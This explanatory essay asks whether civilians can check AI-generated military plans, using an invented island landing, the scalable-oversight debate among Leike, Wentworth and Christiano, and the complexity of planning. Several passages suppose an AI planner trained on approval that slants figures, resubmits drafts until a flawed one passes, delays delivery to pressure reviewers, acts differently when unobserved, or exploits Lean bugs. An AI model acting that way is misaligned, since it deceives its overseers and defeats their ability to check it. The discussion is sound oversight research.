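# Whether AI Military Plans Are Easier to Check Than to Make

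## Military plans, the people who review them and what checking means

A military plan sets out what armed forces intend to do, the goal, the forces and timetable required, the assumptions made and the fallback options. In the United States, as in other democracies, officers write these plans and civilians, some of whom have never served, decide whether to accept them. This division of labor assumes that judging a plan takes less military skill than making one. AI systems now do part of the planning, and later systems may plan better than any human staff, which would give much more reason to doubt that assumption.

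The planner is whoever produces the plan, whether a staff of officers, an AI system or both. The reviewer has to approve, reject or question the plan, and the hard case is a reviewer who is a civilian official without military training. Checking means judging a finished plan. Computer scientists call this verification or evaluation and distinguish it from generation, which here means making the plan.

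### What a plan contains

The island plan is an invented example that has all the parts of a military plan but is small enough to keep in mind. A government plans to land a brigade on an island to deter a neighbor from seizing it. Six ships carry the brigade, which is a few thousand soldiers with their vehicles and supplies, and either of the island's two ports can take all six ships. The planner gives each port a 0.9 probability of being open when the ships arrive. If the ships find one port closed, they divert to the other, so the plan fails only if both are closed. If the closures are independent, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

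A plan's stated assumptions are the things it needs that the planner has written down. Here they include the two figures of 0.9 and the claim that either port can take all six ships. The second port is the fallback. A plan may also have hidden dependencies, which are things it needs that the planner has not written down.

Real plans have the same parts but are much longer. Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the US armed forces' planning manual, sets out a basic plan in five paragraphs, on the situation, the mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and control, followed by annexes on intelligence, supply, communications and other matters. The most detailed contingency plans (plans for a crisis that may never come) also include a database of units that lists where each one starts, where it must go and the order of movement. A reader without training will understand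 little of that database but will find the assumptions easier to follow. The manual defines an assumption as a supposition about the present or the future that planners treat as true because they lack facts. They should use one only if it is logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. Fallbacks are either branches, which are options for when events take another turn, or sequels, which are the operations that would follow a success, a stalemate or a defeat.

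### How a staff makes a plan

A staff starts from an order or guidance, and its first job is mission analysis. The officers separate the tasks the order names from those it only implies, note what they must do and what they may not do, and list the known facts and the assumptions they are making where facts are missing. They then write a short statement of the mission. In the island plan, this is the stage when somebody decides that deterring the neighbor means putting a brigade ashore by a certain date. That decision looks settled to a reviewer who sees only the finished plan, although it may be the most debatable part of the document.

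Next the staff drafts several courses of action, or possible ways to carry out the mission. The options might be to ship the brigade, fly in a smaller force, or keep warships offshore and land nobody. Officers then play out each course of action move by move against an imagined enemy and note where it runs into trouble. They compare the ones that still look workable, often by scoring them against weighted criteria.

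The choice of weights can determine which option wins. Suppose the criteria are speed and staying power, and the sea option scores 2 for speed and 4 for staying power, while the air option scores 4 and 2. If staying power counts double, the sea option wins by 10 points to 8. If speed counts double, the air option wins by the same margin. A reviewer doesn't need command experience to ask who chose the weights. The staff writes the full plan only after the commander has seen the scores and chosen a course of action.

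Gallitelli (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that scores of this kind look more reliable than they are. The study, by an Italian Army major, examines how AI might affect the land forces' version of this sequence. He expects AI to produce more courses of action, faster, and to reduce staffs' workload somewhat. He also expects it to reinforce military organizations' long-standing tendency to give too much weight to whatever they can count.

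### The doctrinal tests

Joint Publication 5-0 has five tests for a course of action. Staffs use them to reject bad candidates early, and they are also the closest thing a civilian reviewer has to an official checklist.

| Test | Meaning | Applied to the island plan | What it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | It accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance | Would a brigade on the island deter the neighbor? | Military knowledge and political judgment |
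| Feasible | The forces can do it with the time, space and resources they have | Can six ships carry the brigade and unload at a single port in time? | Military knowledge |
| Acceptable | The likely gain justifies the cost and the risk | Is the island worth the possible losses and the chance of a wider war? | Political judgment |
| Distinguishable | It differs enough from the other courses of action | Is the alternative more than the same landing a week later? | Careful reading |
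| Complete | It covers who, what, where, when, how and why | Who supplies the brigade once it is ashore? | Careful reading, and enough military knowledge to notice a gap |

Lay reviewers are weakest at judging feasibility. An official can multiply the number of vehicles by the minutes each takes to unload, but knowing whether the minutes are right takes experience on docks. Acceptability is for civilian officials to judge, since elected governments answer for the lives and money lost in wars. But they have to weigh the gain against the planner's estimate of losses. If the planner writes 50 dead when an honest estimate would be 5,000, even an official with sound political judgment will reach the wrong answer.

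Adequacy is partly a military question and partly a political one. A reviewer has to judge whether the brigade could hold the island against an attack, and also guess whether its presence would persuade the neighbor's government to leave the island alone. A general isn't especially qualified to make that guess, and even the military question is hard for soldiers. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence's database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, from which Lawrence argues that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help to explain who wins. But Lawrence and Trevor Dupuy, the retired colonel whose theories he builds on, both also count morale, training, cohesion, surprise and the adaptability of commanders among the causes, and several of these are hard to measure. An expert reviewer therefore has a real advantage over a civilian in judging adequacy, but a smaller one than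 in checking unloading times.

The test of distinguishability is more important than its name suggests. A staff that has already made up its mind can present its preferred option alongside two that nobody would choose, which leaves the reviewer without a real choice.

### Who reviews plans on the civilian side

In the United States the combatant commands prepare the plans. These are the headquarters that run operations in a region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or that perform a function such as transport. Their commanders answer to the Secretary of Defense, who is a civilian, and through the Secretary to the President. The official with the clearest legal part in the matter below the Secretary is the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War. The statutes keep the older name.)

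The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy has a narrower legal role in reviewing plans than before 2018. Section 134 of Title 10 of the US Code, as published in govinfo's *Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, makes the Under Secretary responsible for developing policy guidance on how the combatant commands prepare campaign and contingency plans and how the department reviews them. Until 2018, the Under Secretary also had to assist the Secretary "in reviewing such plans". Congress removed that duty when it rewrote the paragraph that year, and extended the guidance to campaign plans. Under the current text, the Under Secretary sets the policy for how others review plans, and takes part in the review itself to the extent that the Secretary assigns that work under the section's general clause on duties.

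The section also doesn't require the Under Secretary, who writes the guidance on war plans, to have any particular expertise. The President must appoint someone from civilian life, and nobody may take the post within seven years of leaving active duty as a commissioned officer of a regular component. Someone who has never served in the military can hold it. By contrast, the next section of the Code requires the department's Comptroller to have significant experience of budgets, financial management or audit in complex organizations.

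In practice, much of the review happens in conversation. During planning, commanders brief the Secretary or other senior leaders at what the doctrine calls in-progress reviews, where a civilian can object to a goal or an assumption before the staff has built hundreds of pages on it. An AI planner that wrote a full plan in an afternoon could replace these conversations, or it could equally allow more of them, since an official who disliked an assumption could have a new plan the next morning.

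### Three questions for a reviewer

The five tests are for staffs sorting their own options. A civilian who receives someone else's plan needs to settle whether the forces can carry it out, whether it is a good way to reach the goal, and whether the planner has left out or slanted anything.

A plan can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The six ships might land the brigade exactly on schedule but achieve nothing, because the neighbor never wanted the island. Or the landing might be both workable and wise, but a planner set on recommending it might have left out a cheaper option, such as a squadron of patrol aircraft. Evidence on one question is little help with the others. A rehearsal in port would show whether the brigade can unload in time, but not whether the planner had left out a cheaper option.

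Doctrine covers the first two matters fairly well. Its tests of feasibility and completeness bear on whether the forces can carry out the plan, and its tests of adequacy, acceptability and distinguishability bear on whether the plan is a good one. None of them deals with honesty. Completeness comes closest, but a plan can cover who, what, where, when, how and why and still rest on a casualty estimate that the planner deliberately understated. Leaving honesty out makes sense when a staff is screening its own ideas, but much less sense when the reviewer is an outsider who depends on the planner for nearly every number in the document.

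Slanted numbers are an older problem than AI. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, came from the Ford Motor Company and brought its managerial methods with him. In Vietnam, where captured ground meant little, the count of enemy dead became a main measure of progress. As a result, according to Gallitelli, units exaggerated enemy casualties and understated their own to please their superiors. He also cites Douglas Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. The people closest to the figures distrusted them, but the civilians at the top kept reading them. Body counts tracked a war in progress and a plan is a forecast, but in both cases the reviewer depends on figures from people with a stake in what those figures show.

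A planner can also slant a plan without meaning to deceive anyone. A staff that has learned which options its general likes will tend to find reasons for them. An AI system trained on its readers' approval could develop a similar tendency.

### AI in planning and targeting in 2026

The US military's best-known use of AI in 2026 is targeting, or choosing what to strike. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the command generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets this way in the first 24 hours, or one every minute and a half. The tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Newer tools are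 designed to be faster. One, described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), consists of software agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction.

A list of targets is only one part of a military plan, which also covers why the war is being fought, which forces should move where, and how the fighting is meant to end. AI is also being used for some of these other parts. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the Iran war, technology experts embedded with US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies, prototyped dozens of applications with its operators. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada built courses of action in 2025. Experimenters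 have begun to score such machine-written options against human work.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, runs a program called Thunderforge that has put planning agents into the commands for the Pacific and Europe. Planning teams with such tools reportedly finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with output at least as good. This figure needs some caution because it comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying a Breaking Defense item about an e-book from the AI contractor Scale AI. The digest identifies the testers only as a leading defense research organization.

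Policy pushes the same way. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January names seven priority projects, including Agent Network, which is meant to develop AI agents for battle management. Kane and Chaudhry note that the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Those requirements include rules about testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient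 AI Development*.

The board can set aside only non-statutory rules, meaning the department's own and not acts of Congress, so it cannot remove the Under Secretary's duty under section 134 to write guidance for the review of plans. But most of what makes a review thorough is practice and internal policy, which section 134 does not protect.

Kane and Chaudhry think the department was right to use the waivers to clear away old obstacles, but that it has built too little in their place. In May it raised the number of AI companies with access to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation. A presidential memorandum of June 5 made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not assign it to an office or direct any money to it. The department also missed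 its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects.

Testing a planning system is a separate job from checking its plans, but it makes the checking easier. If evaluators have established that a system reliably gets port capacities right, a reviewer can spend the time checking something else. When the department waives or shortens that testing, the reviewer has more to check. Reviewers are already at a disadvantage because language models write fluently and supply exact coordinates and ranked lists, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that such polish makes people more likely to defer to the machine.

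All of these systems do parts of a staff's work, under officers who could in principle do it themselves. A superhuman plan would be better than anything the best human staff could make, and that staff might not fully understand the reasons behind it. Nobody has yet shown a whole campaign plan of that quality. If one arrives, the colonels who now explain plans to the Under Secretary may be unable to follow it either, and the Under Secretary, a civilian, would have a plan that no officer wrote and perhaps none could explain. AI researchers call the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their judges "scalable oversight", and much of their optimism about it starts from the idea that checking is easier than making.

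## The argument that checking is easier than making, and its critics

AI developers faced the reviewer's problem when they trained language models. In a standard method, people rate a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Jan Leike was working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI when he gave the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). He explained that as AI improves, models take on harder tasks, but people don't get any better at judging the results.

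Scalable oversight tries to make people better judges by giving them AI assistants. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge reliably, then use it to help them judge tasks they can't judge alone. If that works, they can train a stronger assistant on the harder tasks and repeat the process. Each round works only if judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it. Otherwise, the assistant would have to be as capable as the system under review, and someone would first have to check the assistant.

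Leike's main example is a bug in a program written by a language model. The program is too long for anyone to search for every error, but a second model reports that a particular line does the wrong thing on a particular input. A person can follow that input through the line and see whether the report is right, which is much less work than finding the bug.

The same thing can happen with the island plan. Suppose a second AI system tells the official that the largest ship, fully loaded, needs 11 meters of water, and that the channel into the second port is 9 meters deep. The official would never have thought to look up channel depths, but can call the harbor authority for one number and the shipping company for the other, and so confirm that this ship has no fallback port.

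But this helps only with flaws that somebody reports. A planner seeking approval has little reason to report flaws in its own plan, and a reviewer who has confirmed one flaw still doesn't know how many remain. Leike made the same point about software, where a person can verify each bug the assistant finds, but the assistant may miss some.

### P and NP

Computer science has a formal version of the claim. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, however long it takes to find one.

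Loading the ships is a problem in NP. Say the brigade has 300 vehicles of different weights, and each of the six ships has a weight limit. There are 6³⁰⁰ ways of assigning vehicles to ships, a number with 234 digits, so no computer could try them all. Practical methods often find a good load anyway, but computer scientists know of none that works quickly on every problem of this type. But anyone with a spreadsheet can check a finished loading list by adding up the weights on each ship and comparing the six totals with the limits.

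The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of an algebraic counterpart, which mathematicians had regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. By the end of that month, there were still only rumors about P versus NP itself (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

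In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) cites the expected answer as formal support for his principle, but it supports only part of what a reviewer needs. The loading list helps show whether the forces can carry out the plan. Adding up its columns can't show whether the plan is a good way to reach the goal, because that depends on how the plan compares with every alternative, including those nobody has written down. Checking whether the planner has left something out becomes a computing problem only once someone specifies what the plan ought to contain.

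### Evidence from everyday judgment

Leike thinks the principle holds far beyond computing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it.

His most measurable case comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12, for four reviews of three hours each. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time on accepting those rated highest. But NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them (0.25² + 0.75²), so the reviews carry information, but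 less than the 77 percent suggests. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong if they share a blind spot, and the reviewers are researchers in the field.

The sporting example is weaker for war plans because spectators judge a match in progress, with a scoreboard, while a reviewer is more like someone reading the coach's notes before kickoff. Smartphones are a poor comparison too, because a buyer can try one in a shop and read what thousands of owners think of it. Leike himself contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label because buyers would need a laboratory to check. War plans have more in common with economic policies than with phones, and in his talk Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

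Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported in 2023 that analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent American research group, expected language models to draft detailed military plans. The analysts argued that checking a draft takes a person much less time than writing one from scratch, so the armed forces would save staff time even if a person checked everything. They insisted that the checker be well trained or knowledgeable. The report included no measurements of how long checking takes or how many errors it catches.

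One of the analysts, the former Army officer Justin Lynch, also worried about an agent that misunderstands its instructions while trying to help. His example was the knights who murdered Archbishop Thomas Becket in 1170 after taking an outburst by King Henry II too literally. A civilian official may be better than an officer at catching this kind of mistake, because the official knows what the government wanted.

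### Wei's conditions applied to a war plan

How much easier checking is depends heavily on the task, as Jason Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) show. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in moments, and a layperson can tell whether a site like Instagram works, although engineers need years to build one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and the advice to eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds to state but years to test. In the island plan, the loading list is quick to check, like the sudoku, but the claim that a brigade will deter the neighbor is much easier to make than to test, like the diet advice.

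Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. He wrote them to explain which tasks developers can train AI to do, since training needs a quick and reliable score for every attempt. The conditions also separate the parts of a plan that are easy to check from the rest, although Wei did not intend them for human reviewers.

| Wei's condition | Meaning | The loading list | The island plan as a whole |
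|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Met: the totals are within the limits or over them | Not met: historians could still dispute whether the brigade deterred anyone |
| Fast to verify | Checking takes seconds | Met | Not met: the result may take months or years to appear |
| Scalable to verify | A checker can handle many solutions at once | Met | Met only in simulation |
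| Low noise | The result of the check closely tracks quality | Met, if the recorded weights are right | Not met: storms ruin good plans and luck rescues bad ones |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions from better to worse | Met, for instance by spare capacity | Met only once someone has chosen weights for speed, cost and losses |

The noise is a serious obstacle even for a government that could watch its plan succeed. By its own figures, the island plan fails 1 time in 100, while a careless rival plan might fail 1 time in 5. A successful landing has a probability of 0.99 under the first plan and 0.80 under the second, so seeing one favors the better plan by only about 1.24 to 1. A government would need 15 successes in a row to push the ratio past 20 to 1, and none will land a brigade on the same island that many times.

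Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a math competition, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading all of it. In peacetime, defense ministries could, for example, have engineers survey ports and time how long each type of vehicle takes to unload, so that a reviewer in a crisis could compare a plan's figures with the engineers'. This would help reviewers check a plan's feasibility more than its political judgments.

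Wei expects AI to improve fastest at whatever developers can verify, which would make its abilities uneven. An AI planner might then be superhuman at preparing loading lists and timetables long before it was good at predicting how the neighbor's government would react. A reviewer who found the timetables flawless could easily trust the prediction too much.

### The program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle and points out that the analogy with NP is close to circular. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check.

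His counterexample concerns whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Generating a program that halts is easy, since it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, so verifying that an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general.

Someone who makes a thing can stick to what they understand, while a checker has to judge whatever they are given. An official with no training could write a bad but transparent plan for the island, such as sending one ship with a few hundred soldiers to the nearer port. The same official might be unable to judge a planner's 400-page alternative.

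Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and is among the best-known defenders of the principle, replied in the comments under Wentworth's post. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. He can do it by making a 12-inch pile. If someone hands him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can tell the author to try again. A reviewer can accept only the plans that are clearly good and send back the rest, without having to classify every possible plan correctly.

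This is a strong reply, and it gives a civilian reviewer a usable rule. An official who can't follow why the convoy needs three refueling stops may reject the plan until the planner explains them or finds a route without them. But reviewers will also reject some good plans because the reasons for them are hard to explain. With superhuman plans that loss could be large, since the best plan may well be one that no reviewer can follow.

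Time pressure makes rejecting a plan even riskier. A late sand pile harms nobody, but if the brigade has to sail by Friday to arrive before the neighbor moves, rejecting the plan on Thursday leaves the island undefended, which may be worse than accepting a mediocre plan. The planner can add to this pressure by not delivering the plan until Thursday.

Repeatedly rejecting drafts also becomes less safe when the planner's goal is approval. Suppose 5 percent of a planner's flawed drafts look clear and complete to the reviewer. If the planner sends ten flawed drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance is higher if the planner learns from each rejection which explanations the reviewer likes, as a capable one would. An AI system can produce ten drafts in a day. The reviewer should therefore ask for a simpler plan or for evidence from outside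 the planner, such as the record of an exercise in port, and treat a tenth draft with more suspicion than the first.

### A planner that wants approval

Wentworth answered Christiano that checking becomes hard when somebody is trying to defeat the checker. An adversary looks for cases that will fool both the reviewer and the reviewer's tests, so a flawed plan can look as clear as a sound one. He thought this undermined the everyday examples as well, because reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only if reviewers are allowed to miss some of the problems. He suggested that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

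They also disagreed about how much detection is enough. Christiano granted that much fraud goes uncaught, but held that delegating work to AI needs only a meaningful probability of catching it. That is reasonable for repeated work. If a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of spotting each slanted plan, a planner that slants ten in a row has about an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once, and the ministry can then stop using it. For a single plan in a real crisis, the reviewer has only a 20 percent chance of catching the problem. A good record over years of exercises would help if the planner behaved the same way in exercises as in war. In his talk, Leike raised the related worry that a system might learn during training to recognize which tasks people can't check, and behave differently on those.

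Christiano's other defense is that a flaw may be easy to hide, but a person can usually see it once someone points it out. He cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could fairly easily recognize the entries he had looked at as attacks once the code was explained. He asked for examples that stayed hard to recognize even after an explanation, because those would change his mind.

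Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, since people who can't recognize such a flaw won't report having met one. He pointed to juries, which hear each side attack the other's case and are still notoriously unreliable. Civilian officials are in a similar position, since they are also laypeople listening to experts. But a commenter objected that jurors may go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them, so their mistakes don't show that they failed to follow the arguments.

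Christiano suggested settling such disputes in cases where the truth will eventually come out. A programmer who can't convince anyone that a system has a weakness can prove it by breaking in. Military critics can demonstrate some flaws this way. A harbor pilot who thinks the channel is too shallow can take soundings, but an analyst who thinks the neighbor would treat the landing as an act of war can't demonstrate that before the landing.

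Leike concedes much of the point about adversaries. In 2022 he wrote that work designed to mislead may be a lot harder to evaluate than honest work, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. He also left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. If reviewers fear that a program contains an attack, they can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it themselves might be less work than finding the hidden flaw. Similarly, a ministry can rehearse parts of a war plan but can't fight the war to test it, and a civilian who can't write a plan doesn't have the option of rewriting it.

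Training a planner on reviewers' approval could be enough to slant its plans, even if it has no aim of harming anyone. In his talk, Leike raised the same concern about AI systems that propose alignment methods.

He has since become more optimistic about alignment as a whole, but progress on this problem is not the main reason. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that Anthropic, where he now works, devoted much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 to what he calls hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress. These are difficult tasks without a clear standard of success, and he counts alignment research among them. War planning also fits this description. He notes that much of what developers do now relies on people still being able to read and understand what the models produce.

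### Faults that buyers do not look for

Even an honest planner can give a poor plan to a reviewer who doesn't know what to ask for. Wentworth (2024) makes this objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using household objects as examples. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, a desk, chair and screen might hold his neck at a bad angle, but the pain comes hours later and it takes some thought to find the cause. Because buyers don't notice such faults in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

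In the island plan, a comparable fault might be a shortage of drinking water. An official can ask about ships, ports, casualties and cost, get honest answers, and still not learn that the island's wells can't supply several thousand more people in summer. Nobody hid the problem, but the planner was trying to satisfy the people who read plans, and they had never asked about wells.

Christiano did not reply to this post, but several commenters thought it misrepresented him. One wrote that Christiano doesn't consider verification generally easy and thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Another, who shares much of Christiano's outlook, said that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim, because the principle is that checking is easier than making, and Wentworth had argued only that checking isn't easy. A hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against the principle only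 if building a better refrigerator would be less work than noticing the fault. Christiano had made a similar distinction in the earlier exchange, where he accepted that verification is often far from trivial but questioned how much that mattered for delegating work.

The distinction is correct, but it makes the principle less useful to a civilian reviewer. Someone who couldn't write a plan at all will find checking one easier. The government needs to know whether the check is good enough for the stakes in the time available. If a staff needs 1,000 hours to write a plan and a proper review takes 100, checking is ten times easier than making, but an official who has only an afternoon still can't complete the review.

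In the same discussion Wentworth narrowed his claim. His argument needs only one property of a system to be hard to verify, rather than most of them, if people's survival depends on that property. A military plan can fail in the same way. A reviewer might correctly check the ships, the loading list, the fuel and the cost but miss a problem with the wells, and the brigade could be lost as a result. More easy checks would lengthen the review without making the plan safer.

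Defenders of the principle can still point out that people delegate to experts all the time and benefit from it. One commenter noted that he can tell whether a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Another said that when he looks into popular products, most of what he learns is good news, such as clever design choices he had never noticed. But popular products have had millions of users, who complain, return things and buy something else next time, while a plan for one war has never been used. Wentworth similarly describes an expensive product that 100 workers build for a single launch. If it fails, a worker who made one connector may never learn whether the connector caused the failure.

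### Why machine-checked proofs are different

Mathematics now has many results that people can check without understanding them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) hoped human understanding would stay at the center of mathematics. He wrote on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs at the time of the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper proving it impossible to read without AI help.

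Still, mathematicians had good reason to accept the result, because it came with a version that the computer program Lean had checked. The author states the theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof in steps. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of the proof's size or its author's fame. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher obtained from the company's models in November runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. He noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

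A reviewer can safely accept superhuman work if two conditions hold. First, people must settle the statement to be proved in advance and understand it. A mathematician who couldn't follow a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could still read the conjecture and see that it is the right one. Second, the checker must be trustworthy. Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false. He saw no sign that this was happening, but wanted people to fix the weaknesses urgently. Engineers can at least repair specific flaws in a checking program, whereas a tired official's judgment can't be repaired that way.

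War plans mostly fail the first condition. "The brigade deters the neighbor" has no agreed formal statement, and anyone trying to write one would have to make contestable assumptions about what the neighbor's leaders want. Wentworth makes the same point about his refrigerator. An AI might give him a flawless proof that one refrigerator was the best for him, but he couldn't tell whether the proof started from the right values, because he doesn't understand his own well enough.

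Lean could verify that two independent events, each with a probability of 0.1, occur together with a probability of 0.01. People would have to check by other means whether the ports' closures are independent and whether 0.1 is the right figure for each, because the answers depend on the harbors, the weather and the enemy.

People can specify requirements for some parts of a plan in advance. A ministry could require machine-checkable proof that the loading list respects every weight limit, that no ship is due in two places at once, and that the fuel on hand covers the planned route. Its own staff should write those requirements, because an AI planner could leave one out. The official could then spend the afternoon on the port surveys, the casualty estimate and the neighbor's likely response.

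## How hard it is in theory to check a plan

Unlike a loading list, which describes where every vehicle is at a single moment, a plan describes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers in AI planning, the branch of computer science that studies programs for choosing sequences of actions, have worked out how hard various kinds of plan are to check and to find. The simplest kind is far easier to check than to find, but the difference shrinks, and sometimes disappears, as plans come to depend on chance, repetition or an enemy's choices.

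### A fixed list of steps

STRIPS, the standard simple model of planning, represents the world as a list of conditions that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some conditions true and others false. The planner knows the starting situation exactly, and every action always has its specified effects.

Anyone can check a plan in such a world by going through its steps in order. For the island plan, the official first writes down what is true at the start: the brigade and the ships are at the home port, the ships have fuel, and the island's first port is open. Loading requires the brigade and the ships to be in the same place, and afterwards the brigade is aboard. Sailing requires fuel, and afterwards the ships are at the island and no longer at home. Unloading requires an open port with working cranes. If the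 plan has engineers repair the cranes the day after the ships unload, the official will reach the unloading step, find that the cranes don't work yet, and reject the plan. A plan with twice as many steps takes about twice as long to check. Computers do this reliably. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a replay of 1,006 machine-made plans for standard test problems, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries, in which every plan worked.

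Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time.

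A method in Bylander's proof shows how a problem can need little memory but a great deal of time. With 20 conditions, the world can be in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. To find out whether a plan leads from the start to the goal, the computer picks a possible halfway situation and checks whether one plan leads to it and another leads from it to the goal. It splits each half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, only single steps remain, so the computer never holds more than about 20 situations in memory. But it may have to try every situation as the midpoint of every stretch.

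The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Much of the difficulty comes from actions that undo the effects of others, as when a ship that sails to the second port is no longer at the first. If actions could only make conditions true, each useful step would make at least one more condition true, so no plan would need more steps than there are conditions. Finding a plan would then be NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP but no harder.

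The comparison with PSPACE exaggerates the reviewer's advantage, however, because it includes plans too long for anyone to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, and a stack of 20 takes 1,048,575 moves. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) excludes such plans by considering only those about as long as the description of the problem. Under that limit, finding a fixed list of steps in a predictable world is NP-complete, like loading the ships. This is the fairer comparison because military plans have to be short enough for people to carry out, and checking a plan is still far easier than finding one if P and NP differ.

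### Adding chance

Littman and colleagues mainly studied a world in which actions can fail. Their example is building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. If the plan is to dig twice and then build, the two attempts at digging produce a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

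This takes one line because only two conditions matter, the moat and the castle. With more conditions, the checker has to add up the probabilities of many more combinations. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a step-by-step plan is likely enough to succeed is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether more than half of a huge number of equally likely cases turn out well. Every problem in NP is also in PP, so checking a plan under uncertainty is at least as hard as making the loading list.

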